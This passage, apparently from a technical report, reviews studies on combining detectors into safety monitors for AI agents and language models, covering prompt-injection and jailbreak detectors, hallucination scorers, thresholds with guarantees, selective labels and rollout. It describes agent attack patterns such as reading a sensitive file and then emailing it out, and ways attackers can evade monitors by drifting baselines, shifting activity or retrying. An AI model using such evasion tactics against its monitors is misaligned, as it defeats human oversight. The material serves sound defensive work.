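A builder can look for such shortcuts by training a model on the metadata alone. Kim and colleagues did this with a logistic regression on eight features of each reference, including its year, its number of authors and whether it had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always giving the more common answer. This 4.6-point gain was below their 5-point threshold for evidence of a shortcut, but with 1,119 references it is about three standard errors, so the metadata probably do help a little in predicting the answer. Logistic regression would miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of features, as it did with the office accounts and backup agents, so boosted trees would make the check stricter.

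## How large the reported gains are

Most combinations of AI detectors do better than their best single signal, but usually by only about one percentage point of accuracy or 0.03 of AUROC. Gains are larger on made-up attacks, and where one signal catches a kind of case that another misses entirely.

### A fraud detector for agents

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, adapted methods from payment fraud to attacks on AI agents. Just before an agent acts, their system computes 42 features of the session so far. Gradient-boosted trees turn these into a score with two thresholds, one for restricting the action and one for blocking it. The features come in five groups:

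- prompt (11 features): length, suspicious keywords, attempts to override instructions
- session (8): retries, refused actions, changes of subject
- tool (6): which tool the agent wants to use and whether it suits the request
- context (6): whether untrusted content or sensitive files are involved
- fraud-inspired (11): accumulated risk, bursts of risky tool calls, first-time recipients and file paths, and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something out

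These cover metadata, behavioural history and comparison with a baseline. There is no model judgement, and keyword counts are the closest substitute.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. The system scores each interaction after every turn, which gives about 6,000 test points. The text models in the table are logistic regressions on the internal representations of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model.

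| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text model, current turn | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Text model, last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 77% | 43 ms |
| 42 features | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The 42 features give the best AUROC and F1, and they need a single processor thread where the text models need a graphics card. But the detectors run at very different false positive rates. If half of the test points belong to attacks, as half of the interactions do, then

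false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This is 7.3% for the 42 features and 0.6% for the three-turn text model. With one harmful case in 1,000, the same rates would give these results for 100,000 checks:

| | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, last three turns | 55 | 555 | 9% |
| 42 features | 66 | 7,326 | 0.9% |

The 42 features catch 11 more harmful cases and raise nearly 6,800 more false alarms. The 9% is approximate because it depends on a precision rounded to 0.99, and the unrounded value could put it anywhere from 6% to 17%. Both precisions would be lower if more than half of the test points came from attacks. That is likely, because the attack templates run for two to four turns and the average interaction in the test has about 2.5.

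The 42 features might be the better choice at a stricter threshold, as their higher AUROC suggests, but the paper doesn't give both detectors' recall at the same low false positive rate. Recall also understates the protection somewhat, because every turn of an attack counts as harmful, even an innocent opening. The share of attacks stopped avoids this problem, but the paper doesn't report the matching share of harmless sessions interrupted.

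The ablation shows what each group contributes:

| Feature group | AUROC alone | F1 alone | AUROC without it | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Session | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Tool | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Fraud-inspired | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

With all five groups, AUROC is 0.96 and F1 is 0.81. The fraud-inspired group alone achieves most of this performance, and removing the context group raises F1 slightly, to 0.82. However, the full model's F1 is 0.76 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This 0.05 difference is as large as the full model's lead over the three-turn text model, so I would not rely much on F1 gains of this size.

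Combining signals looks more useful when measured by AUROC. The fraud-inspired group alone scores 0.91, the other four groups together score 0.92, and all five score 0.96. Removing the session group lowers F1 more than removing any other group, but AUROC stays at 0.96. The ranking therefore barely changed, and F1 probably fell because the threshold was in the wrong place.

Even the AUROC gain may not carry over to real attacks. The templates contain four attack patterns, and Yu and colleagues designed several features to match them. In one pattern, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails someone outside, and one feature counts the turns between those two events.

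### Six models rating software vulnerabilities

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines eight judgements, such as whether an attack needs a user's help. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had six language models make these judgements from short descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. A meta-classifier then combined the six answers, using features such as how many models agreed. For each judgement, the researchers used whichever of several combiners did best in cross-validation.

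The table shows accuracy on the held-out fifth of the data. The best single model was Gemini 2.5 Flash for attack vector and GPT-5 for everything else.

| Judgement | Always giving the commonest answer | Best single model | Meta-classifier | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 83.24% | 83.94% | 84.19% | 0.24 |
| Attack vector | 73.16% | 89.27% | 90.30% | 1.03 |
| Availability impact | 39.41% | 67.08% | 67.37% | 0.29 |
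| Confidentiality impact | 45.20% | 75.68% | 76.45% | 0.77 |
| Integrity impact | 37.37% | 77.71% | 78.10% | 0.39 |
| Privileges required | 49.95% | 71.44% | 72.23% | 0.80 |
| Scope | 68.28% | 76.04% | 79.12% | 3.08 |
| User interaction | 64.40% | 88.36% | 88.55% | 0.19 |

On average, the meta-classifier was right 79.54% of the time and GPT-5 was right 78.55% of the time. The paper gives no confidence intervals. A gain of 0.19 points on about 6,200 vulnerabilities is about 12 more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The gain on scope is about 190 more correct answers and looks real.

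The models had little to offer each other because they mostly failed on the same descriptions. For availability impact, all six were wrong on 28.7% of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5 was wrong on 32%. If those figures are right, the other five models could correct GPT-5 on only about one in ten of its errors. (The equivalent figure for attack complexity, 17.9%, can't be right, because GPT-5 was wrong on only about 15%.)

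Jafarikhah and colleagues blame the vulnerability descriptions, which often leave out facts such as the privileges an attacker needs. Another model reading the same text can't supply them. Adding metadata about the affected product and the type of weakness made little difference on a sample of 1,000 vulnerabilities.

### Uncertainty scores for hallucinations

Hallucination detectors often rely on signs that a language model is unsure, such as disagreement among repeated answers, low token probabilities or a poor rating from a model that judges the answer. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, combined ten scorers based on such signs in a weighted average and tuned the weights on graded answers.

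The paper states that the combination "typically surpasses its individual components", which is true of most components but not of the best one. On answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the combination beat the best single scorer on one of six question sets (F1 of 0.62 against 0.58), tied on two and lost on three, by 0.01 to 0.04. Both averaged 0.72 across the six sets. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because nobody would know in advance which scorer would be best on each set.

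In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested four models on short questions, programming problems and longer texts. They used four combiners: a tuned weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. The best combiner beat the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings.

For the short questions, they also restricted which scorers the combiner could use. These averages come from their 20 combinations of model and question set:

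| Scorers available | Settings with a gain | Best single scorer, mean AUROC | Best combination, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 11 of 20 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Text only, including agreement among answers | 19 of 20 | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All | 18 of 20 | 0.788 | 0.819 |

Combining scorers helps very little when they are all calculated from the same token probabilities. Combining text-only scorers helps four times as much, perhaps because they compare answers in several ways, from exact wording to meaning. Text-only scorers also require more computation, since the model must generate ten extra answers to each question.

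With all scorers available, the gains range from −0.007 to 0.066. The largest gain is for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of maths questions and depends on only about 80 wrong answers. The confidence intervals, usually ±0.01 or ±0.02, come from 25 random splits of the same questions. They would probably be wider if they also reflected the choice of questions.

One of the 30 wins is doubtful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the question set HotpotQA, the best scorer overall has an AUROC of 0.818, but the best text-only scorer has 0.828, which is impossible if both come from the same run. The full combination's 0.822 would be a loss against 0.828.

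The best combination was also better calibrated than any single scorer in 29 settings. Logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 graded answers. Combinations trained on one dataset and used on a related one still beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 settings.

It isn't clear why the earlier study found so little gain. The best-known difference is that it used F1, which also depends on finding a good threshold. Chauhan and colleagues also used more kinds of scorer and could pick the best of four combiners. In the earlier study, logistic regression did worse than most of the scorers it combined, and Bouchard and Chauhan left it out of their results.

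### Detectors with different inputs

The two detectors of Whisper's hallucinations described earlier were less alike, since one used text and the other used the model's internal states. Combining them raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.900 and F1 by 5.5 points. In one passage, Jasiński and colleagues report an F1 of 65.5% for the internal-state detector on the test data, which would halve the F1 gain. Elsewhere they report the same figure as a cross-validation result, so the test-data label is probably a mistake.

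They also compared which hallucinations each detector caught, this time including a language model as a third detector. All three caught 39% of the hallucinations and all three missed 12%, which were nearly always single short words such as "was". Only one or two detectors caught the remaining half or so, which means a combination could catch many hallucinations that a single detector would miss.

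A simple model shows what size of gain to expect. Assume that each detector's scores follow a bell curve, with the same spread for harmful and harmless cases. Convert each AUROC to z, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it (1.04 for an AUROC of 0.85, 1.28 for 0.90). The best weighted sum of two signals then has

z² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2 × r × z₁ × z₂) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two scores within each class. Two signals with an AUROC of 0.85 reach 0.93 together if they are independent, 0.88 if r is 0.5, and 0.86 if r is 0.8.

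By this formula, the two Whisper detectors would have reached 0.94 if they had been independent. The reported 0.900 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, equal weights would give 0.899, so a plain average would probably have done just as well.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) reported a larger gain. They looked for image models that people had fine-tuned to produce adult content or child sexual abuse material. Producing child sexual abuse material is illegal in many places, even as a test, so their method generates no images. It feeds random noise through the model and classifies its internal activations.

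In a controlled test with adult and ordinary content, combining activations from two parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text encoder and the network that makes the image, raised AUROC by 0.067 and recall by 28 percentage points over using the better part alone. Some fine-tuning changes only the text encoder and leaves no trace in the image network for a detector to find. The gains were smaller on two larger models.

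### What behavioural history adds

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested history alone, but for a different kind of harm. Compaction replaces an agent's long record of its work with a short summary. The study used 590 compactions that another team had replayed several times, both with the summary and with the fuller record. A compaction counted as harmful if the summary led to more errors and repeated calls over the next three actions, which happened in 344 cases.

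The best model predicted whether a compaction would be harmful from the agent's earlier behaviour with an AUROC of 0.66 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). If it cancelled a fifth of all compactions, it would avoid 24.7% of the harmful ones, compared with 20% for cancelling at random.

Part of the problem is that the outcome is noisy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used half of the replays to predict the result of the other half and got an AUROC of only 0.72. History scored 0.64 against the same labels, which is about two thirds of the replays' improvement over chance.

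Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned to use one feature to compare agents that had already written data with agents that had only read it, but the feature was misleading. In 368 of the 494 "written" cases, the agent had only logged in or done something similar, so the label mostly showed that the session had been running for a while. When they ignored logins, writing seemed to go with 0.22 fewer errors and repeats, but that difference disappeared once they controlled for the task and session length. A safeguard that counts past events could easily treat long sessions as risky for the same reason.

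The 0.66 figure is for predicting an agent's confusion rather than misuse, so it may underestimate how well a safeguard would perform. The fraud detector's session features reached 0.86 on their own, but this probably overestimates performance because the attacks were templated.

If an AUROC of 0.66 were typical for history, it would add little to a good content detector. By the formula above, adding history to a signal with an AUROC of 0.85 gives 0.87 if the two are independent, and 0.85 if their correlation is 0.3. But the formula doesn't suit evidence that is rare but strong. For example, dozens of refused folder requests may not help detect most attacks but may be enough to identify a few.

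### The gains side by side

"Missing" means that the study states no figure in its text or tables.

| Study | Signals | Combiner | Data | Best single signal | Combined | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Five groups of session features | Boosted trees | 2,400 synthetic interactions | AUROC 0.91, F1 0.76 | AUROC 0.96, F1 0.81 | Missing |
| Jafarikhah and colleagues | Six language models | Best of several for each judgement | About 6,200 vulnerabilities | Accuracy 78.55% | Accuracy 79.54% | Missing |
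| Bouchard and Chauhan | Ten uncertainty scorers | Tuned weighted average | Six sets of 1,000 questions | Mean F1 0.72 | Mean F1 0.72 | Missing |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Uncertainty scorers of several kinds | Best of four | 20 settings with short questions | Mean AUROC 0.788 | Mean AUROC 0.819 | Usually ±0.01 to 0.02 per setting |
| Jasiński and colleagues | Text, internal states, recording length | Logistic regression | Test part of 3,611 transcripts | AUROC 0.878, F1 62.8% | AUROC 0.900, F1 68.3% | Missing |
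| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Activations from two parts of an image model | Missing | 2,000 fine-tuned models | Missing | AUROC higher by 0.067 | Missing |
| Pakhomov and Nijkamp | Behavioural history only | Boosted trees | 590 compactions | AUROC 0.66 | Not tested | 0.61 to 0.70 |

The rows use different measures and tasks, so ranking them by size means little. Gains seem to be larger when another signal detects more of what the best signal misses. The text encoder reveals changes that don't show up in the image network, but five more language models added almost nothing to GPT-5's reading of a short description. The number of signals matters much less. Combining six calculations on the same token probabilities gained 0.007, while combining two detectors with different inputs gained 0.022.

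A strong best signal also leaves less to gain, as Gemma did in Gosmar and Dahl's test.

### Learned against equal weights

Only one study in the table compares learned weights with equal ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers on several layers of each of three image models, then compared equal voting, weighted voting and stacking as ways to combine them. Stacking did best on one model and equal voting on another. For the third, they report equal voting as best in one place in the paper and weighted voting in another. They call the differences marginal.

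Learned weights were unlikely to perform well in that test. Depending on the model, the data included only 18, 34 or 74 versions specialised in child sexual abuse material, and the researchers fitted the weights on a tenth of the data, which would contain between two and seven of them. The complete detector caught every specialised version, but catching 18 out of 18 is still compatible with a true miss rate of 15%.

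In other detectors, learned weights made little difference when combining Anthropic's probe and classifier or Kohli's nine judges, but they clearly helped Weaver, which had to combine many weak models of uneven quality. Learned weights should help most in that situation.

The choice of weights matters more when the signals differ in quality. Under the bell-curve formula, two independent signals with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.60 give a combined AUROC of 0.904 with the best weights but 0.861 with equal weights, well below the better signal alone. The two Whisper detectors were about equally good, and changing their weights made a difference of only 0.001.

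More flexible combiners sometimes help too. On one set of maths questions, Chauhan and colleagues' tuned weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86, while a random forest reached 0.90 for both Gemini models. On programming problems, the weighted average did about as well as the forest. The study didn't test equal weights, so these results can't show how either method compares with them.

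*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its learned weights for a group of critic models stayed stable when fitted on two different sets of maths problems. This suggests the weights reflect real differences between the critics, but it doesn't show that they improve the result, since a score with stable weights can still do no better than a simple average.

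The missing comparison between equal and tuned weights would take little work. *UQLM* (2025) describes the software toolkit that Bouchard and Chauhan released, which lets users choose default weights, set their own or tune them. Anyone with graded answers could use it to test equal and tuned weights on the same data.

### Evidence from real use

None of the studies in the table measures metadata, behavioural history, comparison with a baseline and model judgement together in real use. The fraud detector comes closest in its choice of signals, but its data are synthetic and it leaves out model judgement. Anthropic used only a probe and a classifier on its month of real traffic, and both examine the conversation itself. ChatGPT's age prediction combines several kinds of signal on real accounts, but OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions how much account age or hours of activity improve on predictions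 from conversation topics alone.

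## Whether a validated score holds up in use

Most of the gains reported so far were measured on test cases from the same sources as the training cases. In use, a score is applied to new users, new tools and attackers who have had time to study it, so its performance can fall even if the builder ran the test well. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a score was built on and those it is later used on.

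### Four causes of decline

The most obvious reason a validated score might fail in use is that it is applied to a new kind of case. Suppose a company trains its score on emails and file reads, then gives its agents a payment tool. Neither the training data nor the old tests included fraudulent payments, so the test results don't show how the score will rate them.

The base rate can also change. If harm drops from 1 action in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the text detector from the earlier examples still catches the same share of harmful actions, but its precision falls from 8% to 0.9%. A score calibrated at the old rate will give probabilities about ten times too high. The ranking is still good, so if the company knows the new base rate, it only has to correct the odds, as it would after training on an artificial mix of cases.

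A signal's meaning can drift. The finance agent's account averaged 4 file reads per session, with a standard deviation of 2. If a software update raises the average to 10, an ordinary session has z = 3 against the old baseline. Recalculating the baseline fixes this, but if it updates automatically, a patient attacker can raise it a little each week until 12 reads look normal. Model judgement can also drift, for example when a provider updates the language model behind it.

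The hardest cause of failure to fix is that people change their behaviour in response to being scored. Suppose 40% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones happen at night. A night-time action then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a daytime one has 0.63. Once attackers learn this and do only 5% of their work at night, the time of day no longer helps distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, but the score still cuts the estimated odds of harm for every daytime attack by more than a third. Retraining corrects this error, and then the attackers look for another signal to exploit.

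Performative prediction occurs when people change their behaviour in response to a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to each new version. Each retraining then changes the model by at most a fixed multiple, below 1, of the previous change. If that multiple is 0.5, a change of 8 points is followed by changes of at most 4, 2 and 1. If it is 1.2, the theorem doesn't guarantee stability, and the score and the attackers may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. The theorem also assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour, which is doubtful for an attacker who has just found a phrase that gets through.

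### Testing on a source left out of training

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a detector's performance drops on sources absent from its training data. The test used 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 data sets. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions planted in emails or tool outputs. The main detector was an activation probe, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

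Fomin first used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which puts prompts from every data set in both the training and test folds, and the probe's AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one data set at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing one, which lowered the AUROC to 0.912. Probes on three other models had also scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, and with this second test their AUROC fell by 0.080 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.154 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.165 for Qwen 3.5 2B.

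Six of the data sets had official test sets, which allow a comparison for each source (the two columns use different samples from it):

| Data set | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
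| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe's false positive rate was 0.8% on the ordinary test but 17.4% on the Enron emails, all of which are harmless. A company that relied on the ordinary test and then ran the detector on its email would get about twenty times as many false alarms as it expected.

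A likely reason is that many of the data sets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can get the right answer by recognising the data set. A separate classifier identified the data set from the same activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on data sets that mix both kinds of prompt, and Fomin doesn't claim to have proved the cause. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data or removing the directions in the activations that identify the data set, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

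The drop in AUROC may overstate how much the ranking worsens. A separately trained probe scores each left-out data set, and pooling those scores assumes they share a scale. Choosing a threshold is still a problem, because the best one ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across data sets.

Leaving out one data set can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. When Fomin left out both sets of direct harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Neither test includes attackers who adapt to the detector, so a small drop in accuracy would not show that the detector can withstand them.

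Fomin also tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, using four different prompts on 10,054 cases. The attacks were all planted instructions.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, prompt that names the attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
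| Activation probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The security-analyst prompt caught the most attacks but flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one data set. The prompt that named the attack caught more attacks and flagged fewer harmless emails than the basic prompt, so the wording affects more than how strict the judge is. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model from 2024, and a stronger model's results may vary less with the wording.

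No detector was best at everything. At a false positive rate of 3%, the guard model Llama Guard caught 97% of direct harmful requests and 27% of planted instructions, while the probe caught 64% of the requests and 60% of the instructions. That difference is a reason to combine them, but Fomin didn't test a combination.

### Do learned scores lose more?

A learned score relies most on the signals that worked best in the past, so it loses more if one of those fails. Suppose two independent signals have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.75. The bell-curve model from the previous section gives these AUROCs for a weighted sum:

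| | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals work as before | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The stronger signal becomes useless | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| The weaker signal becomes useless | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Equal weights work better than weights that favor the strongest signal when that signal fails, but worse when a weak signal fails. A builder who expects attackers to concentrate on the strongest signal therefore has some reason to prefer equal weights.

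Fomin's results give only indirect evidence, because they compare ways of reading a single set of activations. With each data set left out in turn, a small neural network had a lower AUROC than logistic regression (0.841 against 0.912). The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 data sets (Fomin merged two of the 18 for this test), and its AUROC was lower mainly because it did much worse on a few others. A simpler method, which only measures how close a prompt is to the average malicious or harmless one, raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless data sets. But it was less accurate overall than logistic regression (76.0% against 81.8%), so simpler methods do not always do better. Chauhan and colleagues' learned combinations usually still beat the best single scorer on a related data set, which is also evidence that fitted weights can transfer.

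Fixed weights do avoid one danger. They never learn from outcomes, so they can't learn the wrong lesson from outcomes that are missing.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

If a safeguard blocks an email, nobody finds out whether the email would have caused a leak. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples, including medical testing, financial auditing and content moderation.

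Suppose a company blocks every spreadsheet addressed to a new outside domain. In one month it blocks 1,000, of which 50 would have been leaks. Managers release 100 after the senders complain, and one of those turns out to be a leak. The company's records show a 1% rate of harm for these emails when the true rate is 5%, because the managers released the ones that looked genuine. A score retrained on those records would put the emails below the 2% threshold for review. The next month, all 1,000 such emails would go out, including about 50 leaks.

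Counting every blocked email as a leak is no better. The records would then show 901 leaks in 1,000, and the new score would keep blocking 950 harmless emails because the old one did.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that chooses which claims to investigate may keep learning the wrong thing, and must give up some immediate detection to learn about new types of fraud. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining just once on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

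Test results also may not match performance in use. *SR-Fraud* (2026) evaluates a payment-fraud detector on 16,140 transactions, 813 of them fraudulent, that earlier checks had allowed. Its recall therefore applies only to fraud that got past those checks. The researchers also kept all the fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, so they warn that the detector's precision applies to the benchmark rather than to live payments.

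Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this often fails for selective labels. If the company blocks every email of some kind and never checks any, it has no labeled emails of that kind to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore assumes, for its exact estimates, that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.

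Random review makes it possible to check a score on cases the system would otherwise block. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends adding randomness to the live system. In the slides' example, a model blocks charges that score above 50 but lets a random 5% of them through. If 4,000 of those are fraudulent, each represents 20 charges, so about 80,000 of the charges above the threshold were fraudulent.

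A person can often review the sampled actions, so the safeguard doesn't have to let them happen. If the company reviews a random 100 of its 1,000 blocked spreadsheets and finds 5 leaks, it can estimate 50 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 113. It should also sample allowed actions, because reviewing only blocked ones won't reveal the harm that the score misses.

Reviewers can't always tell what would have happened if a blocked action had been allowed, so it also helps to let a small random share of low-stakes actions through. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favouring transactions with a low expected cost or an uncertain prediction. Results from low-stakes actions may not apply to high-stakes ones, but nobody should let through a request for help with a nerve agent as a test. Attackers can exploit the policy by trying repeatedly. If each attempt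 has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. Making the random choice once per account prevents this, unless the attacker has many accounts.

The reviewers should not see the score. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 next to an email will probably look for reasons to call it harmful, and retraining will then treat a label influenced by the score as an independent outcome. The company should also mix random cases in with the flagged ones, so that a case's presence in the queue doesn't reveal its score.

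If some outcomes remain unknown, a builder can use the method of Valdrighi and colleagues, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each missing outcome, then trains the model against a worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. The method is less informative when the limits are wide, and for a new kind of attack, the limits that the evidence supports may be close to 0 and 1.

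### Thresholds with a guarantee

A company can choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors, provided that new cases resemble old ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a monitor that checks a language model's output as the model generates it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a signal falls below the threshold. The signal is usually another model's estimate, updated at each step, of the probability that the output is safe.

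To set the threshold, the builder needs a calibration set, meaning cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. The method then picks the highest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of harmless calibration cases and ε is the false alarm rate that the company will accept. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most 9 false alarms. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next conversation as if it were a false alarm too.

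This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average across the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a rate above the limit. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5%, but it usually needs more data. For a limit of 0.1%, the average version requires at least 999 harmless cases without a false alarm, and the stricter one requires about 3,000.

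The same procedure can limit missed harm instead. With 100 harmful cases and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 9 of them. That threshold then determines the false alarm rate, which may be high.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B and on two collections of harmful conversations. Both versions kept false alarms within their limits. The single threshold detected roughly as many failures as a more complicated monitor that learns a separate model for each step, though which detected more depended on the data. The single threshold detected failures earlier, and on the maths problems it raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution.

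The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of monitor. A detector trained for one of the conversation collections caught nearly all the harmful cases in it, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% in the other collection. With false alarms limited to about 30%, an external checking model caught over 90% of the wrong answers in Mistral's maths solutions, while using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. Schirmer and colleagues suggest combining several signals but did not test this.

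The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any new case could just as well have been in the calibration set. The limit on false alarms concerns only harmless cases, so a change in the base rate alone does not break it. New kinds of case, drifting signals and changed behaviour can all break this limit. A limit on missed harm is especially fragile because attackers choose which cases to send.

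A change in who uses the system can be enough to change a safeguard's overall false-alarm rate. Suppose the safeguard wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary users' actions and 10% of security engineers' actions, and engineers account for 5% of all actions. The overall rate is just under 1%. If the engineers' share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, even though the rate for each group is unchanged.

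### From past data to full use

The builder should first test the score on data from a later period than its training data, for example by training on January to June, setting thresholds on July and testing on August and September. *SR-Fraud* similarly takes its training data and thresholds from earlier periods than its test data. The builder should also leave one whole source out of training at a time, such as a customer, a tool or a team of attack testers, and test on that source. Outcomes take time to become known, and the slides on payment fraud allow about 60 days for labels to arrive. Including more recent cases would count undiscovered harm as harmless.

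The next step is a shadow deployment on live traffic, like Anthropic's month-long test of Constitutional Classifiers++. This shows the flag rate, the delay and the likely workload for reviewers, but the outcomes still depend on what the existing system allows. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from work on small loans. Repayment records showed whether the new model would have been right to refuse loans that the loan officers approved, but there were no such records for loans that it would have approved and the officers refused.

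Suppose a safeguard's new score would block 300 actions that the current system allows, and allow 400 that it blocks. The company can check what happened with the 300, because the current system let them through. Any number of the 400 could be harmful, so the company should have people review a random sample of them before release.

A company can learn more from a staged release if it randomly assigns accounts to the old or the new score. Such a trial can measure the difference between two live systems even though blocked actions have no outcomes, a result from Ben-Michael and others that D'Amour explains. Suppose each group attempts 50,000 actions, and the old score lets through 60 harmful ones while the new score lets through 40. Random assignment makes the number of harmful attempts about equal in both groups, so the new score stopped about 20 more. If it also blocked 120 more actions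 overall, about 100 of those extra blocked actions were harmless. With counts this small, a gap of 20 is only about two standard errors. The comparison also fails if attackers blocked in one group move to accounts in the other.

After release, the company should keep checking calibration on randomly reviewed actions. If 1,000 of them have an average stated probability of harm of 3% but 55 turn out to be harmful, the score is understating the risk, because chance would rarely produce many more than 40. A change in the share of actions flagged is a useful early warning because detecting it requires no labels, but either an attack or a software update could cause it.

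False positives need a separate check for each group of users. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) calculates error rates for each group at one shared threshold, and a company can do the same for teams, languages or new accounts. Small groups need more data, since a team with 50 harmless actions and no false alarms could still have a true false positive rate of 6%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that an apparent difference between groups may come from biased labels. If reviewers distrust one group, they will confirm too many of its flags, and its false positive rate will look lower than it is. Appeals can expose some of the wrongly confirmed flags.

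The company should decide before release what results will make it change or withdraw the score. For example:

- If the ranking holds but the probabilities are off, recalibrate the score and reset the threshold.
- If the ranking gets worse on recent cases, retrain with the randomly reviewed cases included, then repeat the tests.
- If one group's false positive rate exceeds its limit, send that group's flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them.
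- If the composite no longer beats its best single signal, go back to that signal while investigating.

Frequent checks will sometimes fail by chance. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of failing at least once a year even if nothing is wrong. Requiring two failures in a row reduces that to about 11%, but it also delays the response to a real decline by a week. After a serious incident, the company should therefore return to the previous version at once, which is only possible if it has kept that version ready to run.
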